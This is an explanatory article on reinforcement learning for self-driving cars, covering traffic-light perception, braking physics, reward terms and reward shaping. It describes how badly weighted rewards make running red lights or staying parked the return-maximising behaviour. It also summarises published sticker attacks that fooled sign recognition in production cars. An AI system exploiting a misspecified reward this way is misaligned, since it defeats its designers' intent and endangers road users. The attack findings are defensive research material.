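# Reinforcement learning in self-driving cars: from traffic lights and road signs to driving decisions

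## How a traffic light becomes a driving decision

Reinforcement learning is a machine learning method in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, separate code scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the program to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, list Go, StarCraft II, car racing and drone racing among the contests in which such programs have beaten human champions. They also report a surge of papers on driving over the past decade.

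In a self-driving car, reinforcement learning mostly applies to the part of the software that chooses how the car moves. This part, called the policy, is a learned function, usually a neural network, that maps what the car observes to an action such as braking, or to a planned path for the next few seconds. Other software has to find the traffic light before the policy can respond to it, and other software then turns the policy's output into pressure on the brakes. An error at any of these stages can cause the car to run a red light.

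### From camera image to brake command

Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, towards a red light at a junction. The software gets the light's colour from a camera. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the American robotaxi company Waymo, describes using cameras to read signs and light colours. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, provides the geometry of the scene, and radar provides the speed of moving objects.

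The image is a grid of pixel values. Software has to find the traffic lights in it, classify the colour and any arrow, and then work out which lane or movement each light governs. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Perception, All Maneuvers*, argue that most earlier work on traffic lights concentrates on location and colour and leaves matching lights to lanes or movements to later stages. This matching matters at any junction with more than one signal. If a red left arrow hangs beside a green disc, a car may go straight but not turn left, although the camera image is the same in both cases. The software also has to recognise when a light is meant for the neighbouring lane or the next junction down the road.

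A map can record in advance which traffic light applies to each lane and where cars should stop. In Autoware, an open-source package of self-driving software, the mapping guide *Traffic light* requires each road lane at a signal to refer to an entry that links the light, its bulbs and the stop line. Once the car has located itself in a lane, it can look up the right light and stopping place. Waymo also drives with detailed maps but treats them as one more input beside the sensors, since roadworks or a temporary stop sign can make a map wrong. Zou and colleagues' network works without a precise map while driving. It takes the front camera image and outputs a colour and a stop-or-go permission for each of four manoeuvres (straight on, left, right and U-turn).

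The result becomes part of the observation, which is the information the policy receives at one moment. For the red light, the observation might include the car's speed, its distance to the stop line, the colour of the light that applies to it, and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. Some policies receive the camera images directly.

Policies also differ in what they output. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving in the CARLA Simulator* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Some policies in those papers set steering, throttle and brake directly, as continuous values. One chose only between accelerating, holding speed and slowing down. Another chose between following the lane, waiting and changing lane, and then a planner drew the path and a conventional controller steered along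 it. At a red light, this last kind of policy only chooses to wait, and the controller calculates the braking.

Waymo's production system follows broadly the same order but has larger components. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network merges camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other features, and a second network uses these to predict what other road users will do and generate a path for the car. A separate layer checks the path before the car follows it.

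### The red light is an observation, not a reward

Engineers distinguish the observation, which includes the red light, from the reward, which is a number that a program computes during training. The red light affects the reward only because someone wrote a line of code that checks for it. Popular accounts sometimes blur this distinction by giving the impression that a self-driving car collects points as it drives, gaining some for stopping at a red light and losing some for running it.

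A penalty for running a red light is easy to program in a simulator, which holds the exact positions of the car and the stop line and the state of every light. At each moment, the code can check whether the front of the car has crossed the stop line on red, and return a reward of −10 if it has. The training procedure uses these rewards to adjust the policy. Once training ends, engineers can delete the reward code without changing how the policy drives, because the reward was never one of its inputs. A deployed car normally runs a fixed policy and receives no reward.

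Waymo's description fits this pattern. Its driving software, called the Driver, receives rewards and penalties in simulation. The cars run a smaller student model, which Waymo trains to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher model (distillation). Each new version must clear the company's safety process before it goes on the road. A separate evaluation model flags poor driving in the road logs, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training data. A clumsy stop can therefore change a later release, but the car receives no score when it makes the stop. This is Waymo's own account, and it omits the reward formula and the share of driving behaviour that comes from reinforcement learning.

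Keeping the reward separate from the policy's observation also helps with diagnosis. The reward code can use exact information from the simulator, while the policy works from an imperfect camera reading. If the camera misses a red light and the car drives through it, the policy is still penalised, but nothing in its input explains why. Engineers who find a car running red lights therefore have to check whether the light was missing from the observation, the reward failed to penalise the crossing, or training stopped too early.

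### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state, the policy outputs an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the reward code returns a number. "Markov" means that the state is assumed to contain everything relevant to what happens next, so earlier history adds nothing.

| Term | Meaning | At the red light |
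|---|---|---|
| State | Everything about the situation that affects what can happen next | Position and speed of every road user, colour of the light, seconds until it changes |
| Observation | What the policy receives at one moment | Own speed, distance to the line, a reading of "red" |
| Action | What the policy outputs | A braking command, or a path that ends at the line |
| Policy | The learned function from observation to action | A network that outputs braking of 3 m/s² |
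| Reward | A number, computed in training, that scores what the car has just done | −10 for crossing the line on red |
| Discount | A factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards | 0.99 per step |
| Return | The sum of future rewards, with later ones counted for less | Negative, if the car is going to cross on red |
| Value | The return to expect on average from a state, under a given policy | Very low for a fast car close to the line |

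Written out, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗ rₜ

where t counts steps from the present and rₜ is the reward at step t. The value of a state s under a policy π is the average of G over everything that might happen when the car starts in s and follows π. A related quantity, the action value, is the average return when the car takes one particular action first and follows π afterwards. If braking has a higher action value than coasting at some distance from a red light, training should make braking more likely there.

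Training maximizes the return because the car must brake for a red light well before it reaches the line, where it would incur a penalty for crossing. Braking 40 m from the line may bring no immediate reward, but it lets the car stop behind the line seconds later and avoid the penalty. Values carry this information back to earlier states, since the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the value of the state that follows. A state just before a violation therefore gets a low value, and the states leading to it get gradually higher values, back to the point where braking could still have prevented the violation.

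Learning a driving policy doesn't require a formula for how traffic behaves. Li and colleagues note that the probabilities of moving from one traffic state to the next are usually unknown, and most researchers let the policy learn from experience without modelling them. Delavari and colleagues report that more than 80% of the CARLA studies they reviewed used such "model-free" methods.

### Hidden and misread signals

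A real car never receives the full state. A lorry may hide the signal, or low sun may wash out the lamps. Even with a clear view, a single image of a yellow light doesn't show when it turned yellow. A yellow that appeared 0.2 seconds ago looks identical to one that appeared 2.5 seconds ago, but a car 30 m away may have time to reach the line in the first case and not in the second. A policy that uses only the current image must respond to both in the same way.

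Li and colleagues give the standard extension for this, the partially observable Markov decision process. It adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each, given the true state. The policy must then act on evidence about the light rather than its actual state. One remedy is to give the policy a memory of recent observations, so that it has a record of when the yellow began or that the light was red just before the lorry pulled across.

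Misreading a visible light has the same effect as hiding it, and Zou and colleagues measured how often models make this mistake. Their false-go rate is the share of forbidden manoeuvres that a model marked as permitted, and their false-stop rate is the share of permitted manoeuvres that it marked as forbidden. In one comparison, their model had a false-go rate of 13.7% and a false-stop rate of 4.2%, while ResNet-18, a small standard image classifier, had rates of 32.2% and 3.4%.

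Overall accuracy makes the difference between the two models look small, since they got 93.6% and 89.8% of the permissions right. The published rates imply that about 24% of the manoeuvres in the test were forbidden, so a program that always answered "go" would have scored about 76%. None of these figures is a rate of running red lights, because the models judged single images, whereas a moving car takes many images on each approach and can check them against a map. The extra images help less when the same glare or lorry obscures the light in all of them.

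### Copying drivers and writing rules

Imitation learning trains the policy on recordings of human driving, adjusting it until its output for each recorded observation matches the driver's action. At a red light, this produces a natural braking curve without anyone having to write a reward or the car having to run simulated lights to learn. However, plain imitation learning has no term for the consequences of an action. If the training score measures distance from the human path, stopping half a metre short of the recorded position scores the same as stopping half a metre beyond it, even if the stop line lies between the two positions. Reinforcement learning can penalise only the stop beyond the line. It also gives the policy practice in situations created by its own mistakes, which recordings of careful drivers rarely include.

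Autoware's *Traffic Light* documents a module that uses hand-written rules, rather than learning, to decide whether the car stops or goes. The module looks up the light and stop line for the route, takes the most reliable colour reading, and sets a stopping point unless the light is green or shows the matching arrow. It ignores a stop signal that has lasted less than a set time, so that the car doesn't switch back and forth between stopping and going. If the detector found the light earlier but the reading is out of date, the module stops the car; if the detector has never found the light, the module lets the car pass. An engineer can read and object to each of these rules, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. Letting the car pass an undetected light is questionable because the module would not stop for a red light that stayed hidden for the whole approach, though the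 opposite default would stop the car at every green light the detector missed. Autoware lists the dependence on accurate perception as a limitation, and reinforcement learning does not remove it because a learned policy relies on the same cameras.

### Braking from 14 m/s

A policy has to learn some simple physics. A car that brakes steadily at a rate a from speed v travels v²/2a before it stops. From 14 m/s at 3 m/s², that is 196/6, or about 33 m. If the car starts braking one second after the light changes, it first travels another 14 m, for a total of about 47 m.

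Both assumptions match what American traffic engineers expect of human drivers. To set the length of yellow lights, the Arizona Department of Transportation (2019) uses a reaction time of one second and a deceleration of 10 feet per second squared (3.05 m/s²), with an allowed range of 8 to 12 (about 2.4 to 3.7 m/s²). *The Theoretical Basis of the Yellow and Red Clearance Intervals*, a University of Idaho exercise, applies the same standard values to a car at 35 mph and finds that it needs 184 feet (56 m) to stop. Software has its own delays in place of human reaction time, including the time any filter spends waiting for several matching readings before it accepts a change of colour.

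If the car is 40 m from the line when the light changes and brakes at once, it needs a deceleration of 196/80, or about 2.5 m/s², which is gentle. If it starts braking a second later, it has 26 m left and needs 196/52, or about 3.8 m/s², slightly above Arizona's upper limit. It can still stop on a dry road, but passengers will feel it and the driver behind may not expect it.

This is why a yellow light poses a real choice. To stop comfortably after a one-second delay, the car must be at least 47 m from the line when the yellow appears. To reach the line before red without speeding up, it must be no further away than it can travel during the yellow:

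- A yellow of 2.5 seconds covers 35 m. A car between 35 m and 47 m away can neither stop comfortably nor reach the line in time.
- A yellow of 3.3 seconds covers about 47 m, so the two limits meet and every car has at least one good option.
- A yellow of 4 seconds covers 56 m, and a car between 47 m and 56 m away can do either.

Gazis, Herman and Maradudin analysed the first of these situations at the General Motors research laboratories in *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow* (1960). Engineers now call the stretch of road where it arises the dilemma zone. Lengthening every yellow light does not fully solve the problem. The US Federal Highway Administration warns that too short a yellow causes drivers to run red lights unintentionally, while too long a yellow encourages them to do so deliberately because they begin to treat it as more green.

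Rule-based software needs explicit rules for these cases. Autoware brakes beyond its normal limits in the dilemma zone to obey the signal, and it stops whenever it could either stop or continue. The simulated vehicles described in Foretellix's *Junction Behavior*, part of the documentation for a driving-test tool, follow a simpler rule and stop for yellow only if the required braking is below a set threshold. With that threshold at 3 m/s², a car 40 m away stops if it responds at once (2.5 m/s²) and keeps going if it responds a second late (3.8 m/s²). If the yellow lasts only 2.5 seconds, the late car reaches the line 0.4 seconds after the light turns red.

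A policy trained by reinforcement learning has to learn when to stop and when to go without being given these formulas. It learns from the returns that follow each choice, over many simulated approaches at different speeds and distances. It can do this only if the observation includes speed, distance and the light's colour, and it will do better if it can also tell how long the light has been yellow.

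### What a penalty three seconds away is worth

The discount factor γ determines how strongly a later penalty affects the present action. Suppose the policy acts ten times a second, γ is 0.99, and the car is 42 m from a red light at 14 m/s. Unless it brakes, it will cross the line in 3 seconds, or 30 steps. A penalty of 10 for crossing counts as 10 × 0.99³⁰, or about 7.4, which is large enough to influence braking. With γ at 0.9, the same penalty would count as 0.4, and a small reward for keeping up speed could outweigh it until the car was too close to stop. Step length matters as much as γ. At two steps a second, the crossing is only 6 steps away, and with γ at 0.99 the penalty counts as 9.4.

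The figure of 7.4 has to be compared with the penalty for waiting. Suppose the reward code also subtracts 0.01 for every step of delay at the light, to discourage dawdling. A 30-second wait then lowers the return by about 0.95 after discounting, and even an endless wait would lower it by no more than 1, so stopping always gives the better return. If the penalty were 0.1 per step, the 30-second wait would lower the return by about 9.5. Running the light would then give the better return whenever the wait would exceed about 13 seconds, and a policy that learned to do so would be maximising its return correctly.

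## Giving the policy the state of lights and signs

The braking calculations above assume that the policy knows the colour of its light and the distance to the stop line, both of which perception software has to supply. The software has to find the light, classify it, match it to a lane, estimate the distance to the line and combine readings from successive frames.

### From lamp to lane

Traffic lights take up very little of a camera image. *MTA-RL* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a driving system tested in the CARLA simulator, combines the views from three cameras into an image 704 pixels wide that covers 132 degrees, or about five pixels per degree. At 40 m, a lamp 30 cm across spans 0.4 degrees, or about two pixels. That may be enough to show a colour, but it cannot show the shape of an arrow.

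Once software has found the lamp, simple rules can classify its colour quite well. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving scenes, uses a classifier that involves no learning. The classifier selects the bright pixels inside each light's outline and compares their hue with fixed ranges for red, yellow and green. It agreed with human labels on 97.81% of 11,318 lights. Yellow was the main source of error, perhaps partly because the hue ranges for red and yellow overlap. Errors on yellow are especially important because the car has to choose between stopping and going.

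The next step is to link the light to a lane. A map can store this link, but someone has to add it. *Semantic Map Learning of Traffic Light to Lane Assignment* (2023) describes a way to derive it from traffic by comparing each vehicle's movement with the state of each light over time. It counts as evidence for a link if the cars in a lane pull away whenever a particular light turns green, and as evidence against it if they keep driving while the light is red. The method adds up the evidence for each pair of light and lane and assigns the light to the lane if the total is positive. The method cannot distinguish two lights that always change together, but confusing them does no harm until the city changes their timing.

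Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) use no prior map in *TLD-READY*. Their software detects the direction arrows on the road surface, identifies which apply to the car's own lane, and matches those to the arrow symbols on the signals. They expected road arrows to be easier to work with than lamps because the arrows are larger and more visible, though snow or a queue of cars can cover them.

Zou and colleagues tested this method on their own benchmark, along with two methods that reconstruct the lanes and link each to a signal. TLD-READY marked 30.2% of forbidden manoeuvres as permitted, the two lane-reconstruction methods marked 52.3% and 57.2%, and Zou and colleagues' network marked 13.7%. When the three rival methods found no evidence about direction, they used the general signal for the approach, which gives the wrong answer where a green disc hangs beside a red left arrow. The comparison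 probably favours Zou and colleagues' network, because they designed the benchmark, trained the network on its labels, and converted the other methods' outputs to its format.

The car also needs its distance to the stop line, which can be much shorter than its distance to the lamp. Many American signals hang on the far side of the junction, 20 m or more beyond the line. Suppose the line is 35 m away and the software estimates 40 m. A car travelling at 14 m/s would brake at 2.45 m/s² to stop at the estimated position, 5 m past the real line. The software usually corrects the estimate in later frames, but the car must then brake harder. If the correction comes after 20 m of braking, the car has 15 m left and needs about 3.3 m/s².

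### Images, driving quantities and map segments

Engineers can pass this information to the policy in several forms. The table compares what each form leaves out and what happens when the software misses a red light.

| Input | What it leaves out | How a missed red light appears |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Distances and links between lights and lanes, which the policy has to learn | A few misleading pixels, with no separate value that engineers can log |
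| Driving quantities (affordances) | Everything outside a fixed list | "Red light: no", exactly as for a green light |
| Map segments with a light state | The detector's confidence and the time since the last change | "Unknown" or "green" on the car's lane, in a scene that otherwise looks normal |

Raw images preserve the most information but make learning slow. The reward for a good stop arrives seconds after the car should have started braking, and training has to link that reward to a couple of pixels among thousands that changed in the meantime. Reinforcement learning also needs many simulated camera images, which take a lot of computation to produce.

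Affordances reduce the scene to a few quantities that bear directly on driving. In *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving Using Implicit Affordances* (2020), Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde trained an image network to predict such quantities, but gave the policy the network's internal features instead of the predictions. These features can contain more information than the predictions, but an engineer cannot read them.

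Chen and colleagues give the policy the predictions themselves. Their network combines camera images with a lidar view from above and predicts nine values:

- the car's sideways offset from the lane centre and its angle to the lane
- the distances to the vehicle ahead, the traffic light, the stop sign and the nearest pedestrian
- yes-or-no indicators for a red light, a stop sign and an imminent collision

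The car's speed and its previous steering and pedal commands bring the total to 12 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained the prediction network on about 220,000 CARLA frames with exact labels, then trained the policy on the network's outputs.

On test frames, the red-light indicator scored 99.13% and the stop-sign indicator 92.25%. The score is the number of frames in which the prediction and the truth are both "yes", divided by the number in which at least one is. When Chen and colleagues removed the lidar measurements, the red-light score rose slightly, to 99.41%, but the error in the distance to the light grew from 0.312 to 0.542. Lidar therefore helped the network locate the light but not read its colour. If the distances are in metres, which the paper does not state, both errors are small compared with a braking distance of 33 m.

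The lidar view covers a 32 m square centred on the car, so it reaches only 16 m ahead. That suits the tests, in which average speeds stayed below about 17 km/h. A car at 50 km/h has to start braking about 33 m from the stop line, which is beyond the lidar view, so this system would have to judge the distance from the cameras alone.

The short list also omits distinctions that the policy needs, such as a separate value for yellow. If yellow counts as "not red", the policy gets no warning before the light turns red. If it counts as "red", the policy cannot distinguish a light that has just changed from one that has been red for a minute. Stop signs raise a different problem, because the car may still detect the sign after stopping at the line. Unless the indicator switches off or the policy has a memory, the policy has no record that the car has already stopped and is allowed to go.

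Chen and colleagues argue that affordances make learning faster and more stable than raw images do. Their ablations vary the sensors and the reward but don't train the same policy on raw images, so the argument rests mostly on the design.

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, describes a policy that receives the road as up to 256 short map segments. Each segment has ten numbers: four for its two endpoints, one for its type, one for the speed limit, and four for the state of its light (unknown, red, yellow or green). If a segment has no signal, the last four numbers are zeros. The input can therefore show a red light for the left-turn lane and a green one for the lane beside it, which a single red-light indicator cannot do.

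This format depends on an earlier program linking each light to the correct lane. If that program assigns the neighbouring lane's green light to the car's own lane, the input will clearly but wrongly indicate that the car may go. The input also includes 0.8 seconds of history for each vehicle but none for the lights, so it doesn't directly show how long a light has been yellow. The vehicle histories provide some indirect evidence about a light's colour, because they can show cars ahead braking for it.

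### Driving with and without the light

The Xiaomi team tested how much the light state adds by training policies with and without those four values. The team scored the policies on nuPlan, a benchmark that starts simulated drives from recordings of real traffic. It rates 15 seconds of driving from 0 to 100 for progress, safety, compliance and comfort. Other vehicles repeat their recorded movements in the non-reactive mode, while a simple car-following model drives most of them in the reactive mode.

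| nuPlan test set | Mode | Without light state | With light state | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | Non-reactive | 93.35 | 94.76 | 1.41 |
| Val14 | Reactive | 93.19 | 93.62 | 0.43 |
| Test14-hard | Non-reactive | 86.49 | 88.35 | 1.86 |
| Test14-hard | Reactive | 85.41 | 85.70 | 0.29 |
| Test14-random | Non-reactive | 93.48 | 95.21 | 1.73 |
| Test14-random | Reactive | 92.24 | 93.89 | 1.65 |

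All six scores rose, by 1.2 points on average. The gains do not measure obedience to red lights, because nuPlan's score does not count red-light violations and neither policy received a penalty for them in this test. More likely, a policy given the light's state moves with the surrounding traffic instead of driving into it.

The gains are also small compared with the variation between training runs. For a later experiment on rewarding red-light compliance, *DriveZero* reports another policy with the light input, trained in what it describes as the same setup. That policy scored 84.85 on the non-reactive Test14-hard set, 3.5 points below the policy with the light input in the table and 1.6 below the one without it. It beat the policy without the light input on four of the six scores and tied on one. The light state probably helps, but reliably estimating how much would require several training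 runs of each kind.

### How sure the car must be before it goes

Perception software rarely establishes the colour of a light with certainty, so the car has to act on a probability. Let p be the probability that the light is red, C the cost of running a red light, and d the cost of stopping needlessly. Going has an expected cost of pC. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)d, since the stop is needless only if the light is not red. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

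pC > (1 − p)d, or p > d/(C + d)

With C at 10 and d at 0.5, the car should stop if the probability of red exceeds about 5%. With d at 2, the threshold rises to about 17%. The right value of d depends on the situation. A needless stop on an empty road wastes a few seconds, but with a lorry close behind it could cause a collision. A classifier that outputs only the more likely answer in effect applies a threshold of 50%, which is right only if both mistakes are equally bad.

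These penalties can reverse the ranking of two perception models. Zou and colleagues also tested Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a general-purpose model that had no training on their task. It marked 1.3% of forbidden manoeuvres as permitted and 48.8% of permitted ones as forbidden, compared with 13.7% and 4.2% for their own network. About 24% of the test's manoeuvres were forbidden, so with C at 10 and d at 0.5, the total penalty per 100 manoeuvres is about 22 for Nemotron and 35 for Zou and colleagues' network. With d at 2, the totals are 77 and 39. A car that stopped at half of all green lights would be unusable, so 0.5 is probably too low a penalty for a needless stop. It would be better to keep the more accurate network and lower its threshold for stopping, provided that a light it rates as 5% likely to be red is red about 5% of the time.

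If a reading is doubtful, the car can wait for more before deciding. At 60 m from the line and 14 m/s, it has 27 m, or about 1.9 seconds, before it must start braking to stop comfortably in the last 33 m. At ten frames a second, it can collect 19 more readings, and lifting off the accelerator early gives it time for a few more.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning can learn to behave as if it calculated this threshold. Its training has to include misread lights at realistic rates, and its observation has to contain some sign of doubt, such as a probability or an "unknown" value. A policy that has only ever received the true colour in simulation has never been penalised for trusting a green reading. For its real cars, the Xiaomi team mixed recorded outputs of the onboard perception software, including its errors, into the training inputs.

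### Why ten frames can repeat one mistake

Suppose a car reads lights with the error rates of Zou and colleagues' network, and that 24% of manoeuvres are forbidden. After one "go" reading, the probability that the manoeuvre is in fact forbidden is

0.24 × 0.137 / (0.24 × 0.137 + 0.76 × 0.958) ≈ 4.3%

This is just below the 5% threshold, so the car may go. If the errors in successive frames were independent, three "go" readings in a row would reduce the probability to about 0.09%, and ten would make it negligible.

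Errors in successive frames are rarely independent, because they tend to share a cause. The sun behind a signal hardly moves in a second, and a light matched to the wrong lane stays mismatched in every frame. If the cause of the first misreading persists, the next nine "go" readings add no information and the probability stays at 4.3%. A program that multiplies the evidence as if the frames were independent then assigns a very high probability to a wrong reading. At ten frames a second, the car also travels 7 m while waiting for five frames to agree.

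Flickering lamps can make such a failure repeat from frame to frame. Many LED signals switch on and off too fast for people to notice. Suppose a lamp pulses 100 times a second and is dark for half of each 10-millisecond cycle. A camera with a 1-millisecond exposure has a 40% chance of capturing it fully dark. At 20 frames a second, exactly five pulses pass between frames, so every frame captures the lamp at the same point in its cycle, and the light can look dark for the whole approach. At 30 frames a second, that point shifts from frame to frame, and at least one frame in three shows some light. An exposure longer than 5 milliseconds always captures part of a pulse, but it blurs moving objects and makes bright scenes harder to expose correctly.

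Evidence from a different source is more useful than another frame from the same camera. That source can be a second signal head at the same junction, a camera with a different exposure, or the behaviour of other road users. For example, if cross traffic is streaming through the junction, a green reading is probably wrong.

### Hidden, washed-out and unlit signals

A lorry can hide a signal until it is too late for a gentle stop. If a car's camera is 1.5 m above the road and 20 m behind a lorry 4 m high, the lorry hides a signal 5 m up at the stop line until the car is 28 m away. At 14 m/s, the car must then brake at 3.5 m/s² to stop at the line, which is firm but possible. If the signal is 20 m beyond the line, the car first sees it 8 m before the line and cannot stop in time. A longer gap or a lower speed solves this, but the policy will choose them only if its observation shows that a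 signal ahead is out of sight.

Low sun can wash out a lit lamp, which tends to produce no reading. Sunlight reflected from a lens can make an unlit lamp look lit, which tends to produce a false reading. A missing reading is safer than a false one only if the software treats it as a reason for caution.

Some training labels don't distinguish an unclear signal from permission to go. In Zou and colleagues' benchmark, a direction with no signal of its own gets the label "none", which means the car may go. This makes sense for the many right turns that have no dedicated light. The annotators discarded the most ambiguous images, but in the rest they also used "none" when they could not reliably tell which light applied. A network trained on these labels will therefore sometimes output "go" when a person could not tell which light applied.

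In many American states, a car must treat a signal that has lost power as a stop sign. It may drive on where there is no signal, but should slow down where a lorry hides one. Neither Zou and colleagues' four colour labels (none, red, yellow and green) nor Chen and colleagues' red-light indicator has a value for an unlit signal. The format in *DriveZero* separates "unknown" from "no signal", although "unknown" could mean either a hidden lamp or a dead one. To tell these cases apart, the software needs a map that records the signal or a detector that recognises its dark housing.

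Colour rules can also assign a colour to an unlit lamp. If the classifier in *AnchorReasoning* finds fewer than ten bright pixels, it examines every pixel inside the outline, and its brightness threshold for green is low. A small greenish reflection on a dark housing could therefore count as a green light.

### Altered signs

People can tamper with road signs. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) showed that stickers on a stop sign could make an image classifier misclassify it as a different sign. Their method, RP2, and its successors raised the worry that vandals could make self-driving cars ignore stop signs. However, most of these experiments tested research models, and cars on sale use different software that attackers cannot inspect.

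In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested sticker attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They reproduced RP2 and two later methods, used two publicly available detectors to design the stickers, and applied them to stop signs and 25 mph signs. They then drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

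Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car, succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models not used to design the attacks. RP2 had a reported rate of 18.9% on such models, yet it was one of the two attacks that worked every time on the vulnerable car. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for any particular model of car.

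The cars' memory of signs may explain many of the failures. Wang and colleagues showed each car an unaltered sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to fool it every time it could detect the sign, but to make it accept a false sign, the attacker has to fool it only once. If the car had five independent chances to read a sign and the attack worked half the time, hiding would succeed in 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of approaches, and a false sign in about 97%. Real chances are not independent, for the same reason that frames are not, so the true gap is probably smaller.

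*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a later test that fits this pattern. The researchers tried to make two production cars display a sign of the attacker's choice, either a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" warning. They drove past ten times in each scenario on a sunny afternoon, clearing the car's memory between runs, and reported an overall success rate of 97%. The cars, the attack and the goal all differed from those in the earlier tests, so this figure does not show that cars became more vulnerable.

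Both sets of tests measured what appeared on a display, not whether the car braked or drove through a junction. A car that also has a map of stop signs can detect when a known sign is missing or an unexpected one appears, though it then has to determine which source is out of date. Remembering a sign until the car has passed it works because signs rarely change. Doing the same for a traffic light would be dangerous, because a light that was green five seconds ago may now be red.

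## Writing a reward for stopping, yielding and making progress

Even a policy that detects every red light will learn to stop only if stopping earns a higher return than driving on. The reward must also make the car set off on green, give way to others and reach its destination. Designers usually write a separate term for each aim, then combine the terms into one number per time step.

### Common terms and their effects

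The last column of the table gives a behaviour that would maximise the return if the term were the only one in the reward.

| Term | When it applies | Best behaviour under this term alone |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Every step, in proportion to distance gained along the route | Drive as fast as possible, through red lights if need be |
| Collision | Once, on contact | Stay parked out of the way |
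| Leaving the road | Once, at the edge of the drivable area | Stay parked |
| Red light | Once, on crossing the line on red | Never reach the line, even on green |
| Stop sign | Once, on crossing without having stopped | Never reach the sign |
| Speed | Every step, highest at a target speed | Hold the target speed in any direction |
| Comfort | Every step, as a penalty for abrupt braking, acceleration or steering | Stay parked or, if already moving, coast through the red light |
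| Goal | Once, on arrival | Reach the destination by any means |

A parked car avoids nearly every penalty in the table, so the reward needs at least one term that rewards movement. That term also creates an incentive to run red lights, which the rest of the reward design must outweigh.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts published reward terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. It cites twelve papers that use the simplest safety term, a fixed penalty for any collision, and nine that leave out comfort. Under traffic rules, it lists five papers that reward staying in lane, four that penalise speeding and one that covers right of way, but no term for red lights or stop signs. Delavari and colleagues reviewed CARLA studies a year later and also described reward design as a balance between safety, comfort and efficiency.

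How a reward term is calculated matters as much as whether it is included. A fixed collision penalty is the same for a parking bump and a crash at 50 km/h. Abouelazm and colleagues describe an alternative that multiplies the penalty by v² + 0.5, where v is speed in m/s, so the penalty for a collision at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) is about 130 times the penalty at 1 m/s. Progress terms can also reward the wrong behavior. A term that rewards speed also rewards driving away from the destination, and one that rewards a shorter straight-line distance to the destination can penalize the car for following a bend in the road. Measuring distance along the planned route avoids both problems.

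Reward functions rarely include a separate term for yielding. Most cover it by penalising collisions, and some also penalise a short time to collision, the time until two road users would meet if both kept their present course and speed. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) projects every vehicle and pedestrian one second ahead and halves the reward if the car's outline would overlap another. At 14 m/s, the car travels 14 m in that second, less than half the distance it needs to stop comfortably. The term therefore penalises close calls, and the policy has to learn from later losses of reward that it should have slowed down earlier. A car that pulls out and forces someone two seconds away to brake incurs no penalty from this term.

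### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and ending the drive

A sparse reward is zero at almost every step. With the goal reward, for example, a policy that starts by pressing the pedals at random will almost never reach a destination a kilometre away, so training has almost no successes to reinforce. Delavari and colleagues identify sparse rewards as a persistent problem in CARLA research. Dense rewards, such as those for speed or lane position, make learning easier by giving feedback at every step, but they also prescribe how to drive, and the designer may prescribe the wrong behaviour.

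The code can also end the episode (the simulated drive) when the car commits a violation, so the car loses any reward it could have earned afterwards. Chen and colleagues subtract 100 for running a red light and end the episode. Their lane and speed terms add up to 1.85 per step, and with γ at 0.99, an endless drive at that rate would have a discounted return of 185. Ending the episode can therefore reduce the policy's return by more than the explicit penalty does.

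This works only if the rest of the drive has a positive value. If the average step earned −0.5, the remaining drive would be worth about −50, and the car would score better by crashing at once for a penalty of 10. Ending the drive also prevents the car from practising what to do next, such as clearing the junction after stopping too far forward.

### Shaping without changing the best policy

Reward shaping adds small intermediate rewards, such as one for slowing before a red light. A badly chosen addition can make a different policy optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward whenever the car moves from state s to state s′:

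F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a drive of T steps, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

All the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which doesn't depend on what the car does. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The guarantee requires Φ to depend only on the state, γ to match the discount used in training, and the final potential to be zero. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any shaping reward outside this form can change the best policy in some environment.

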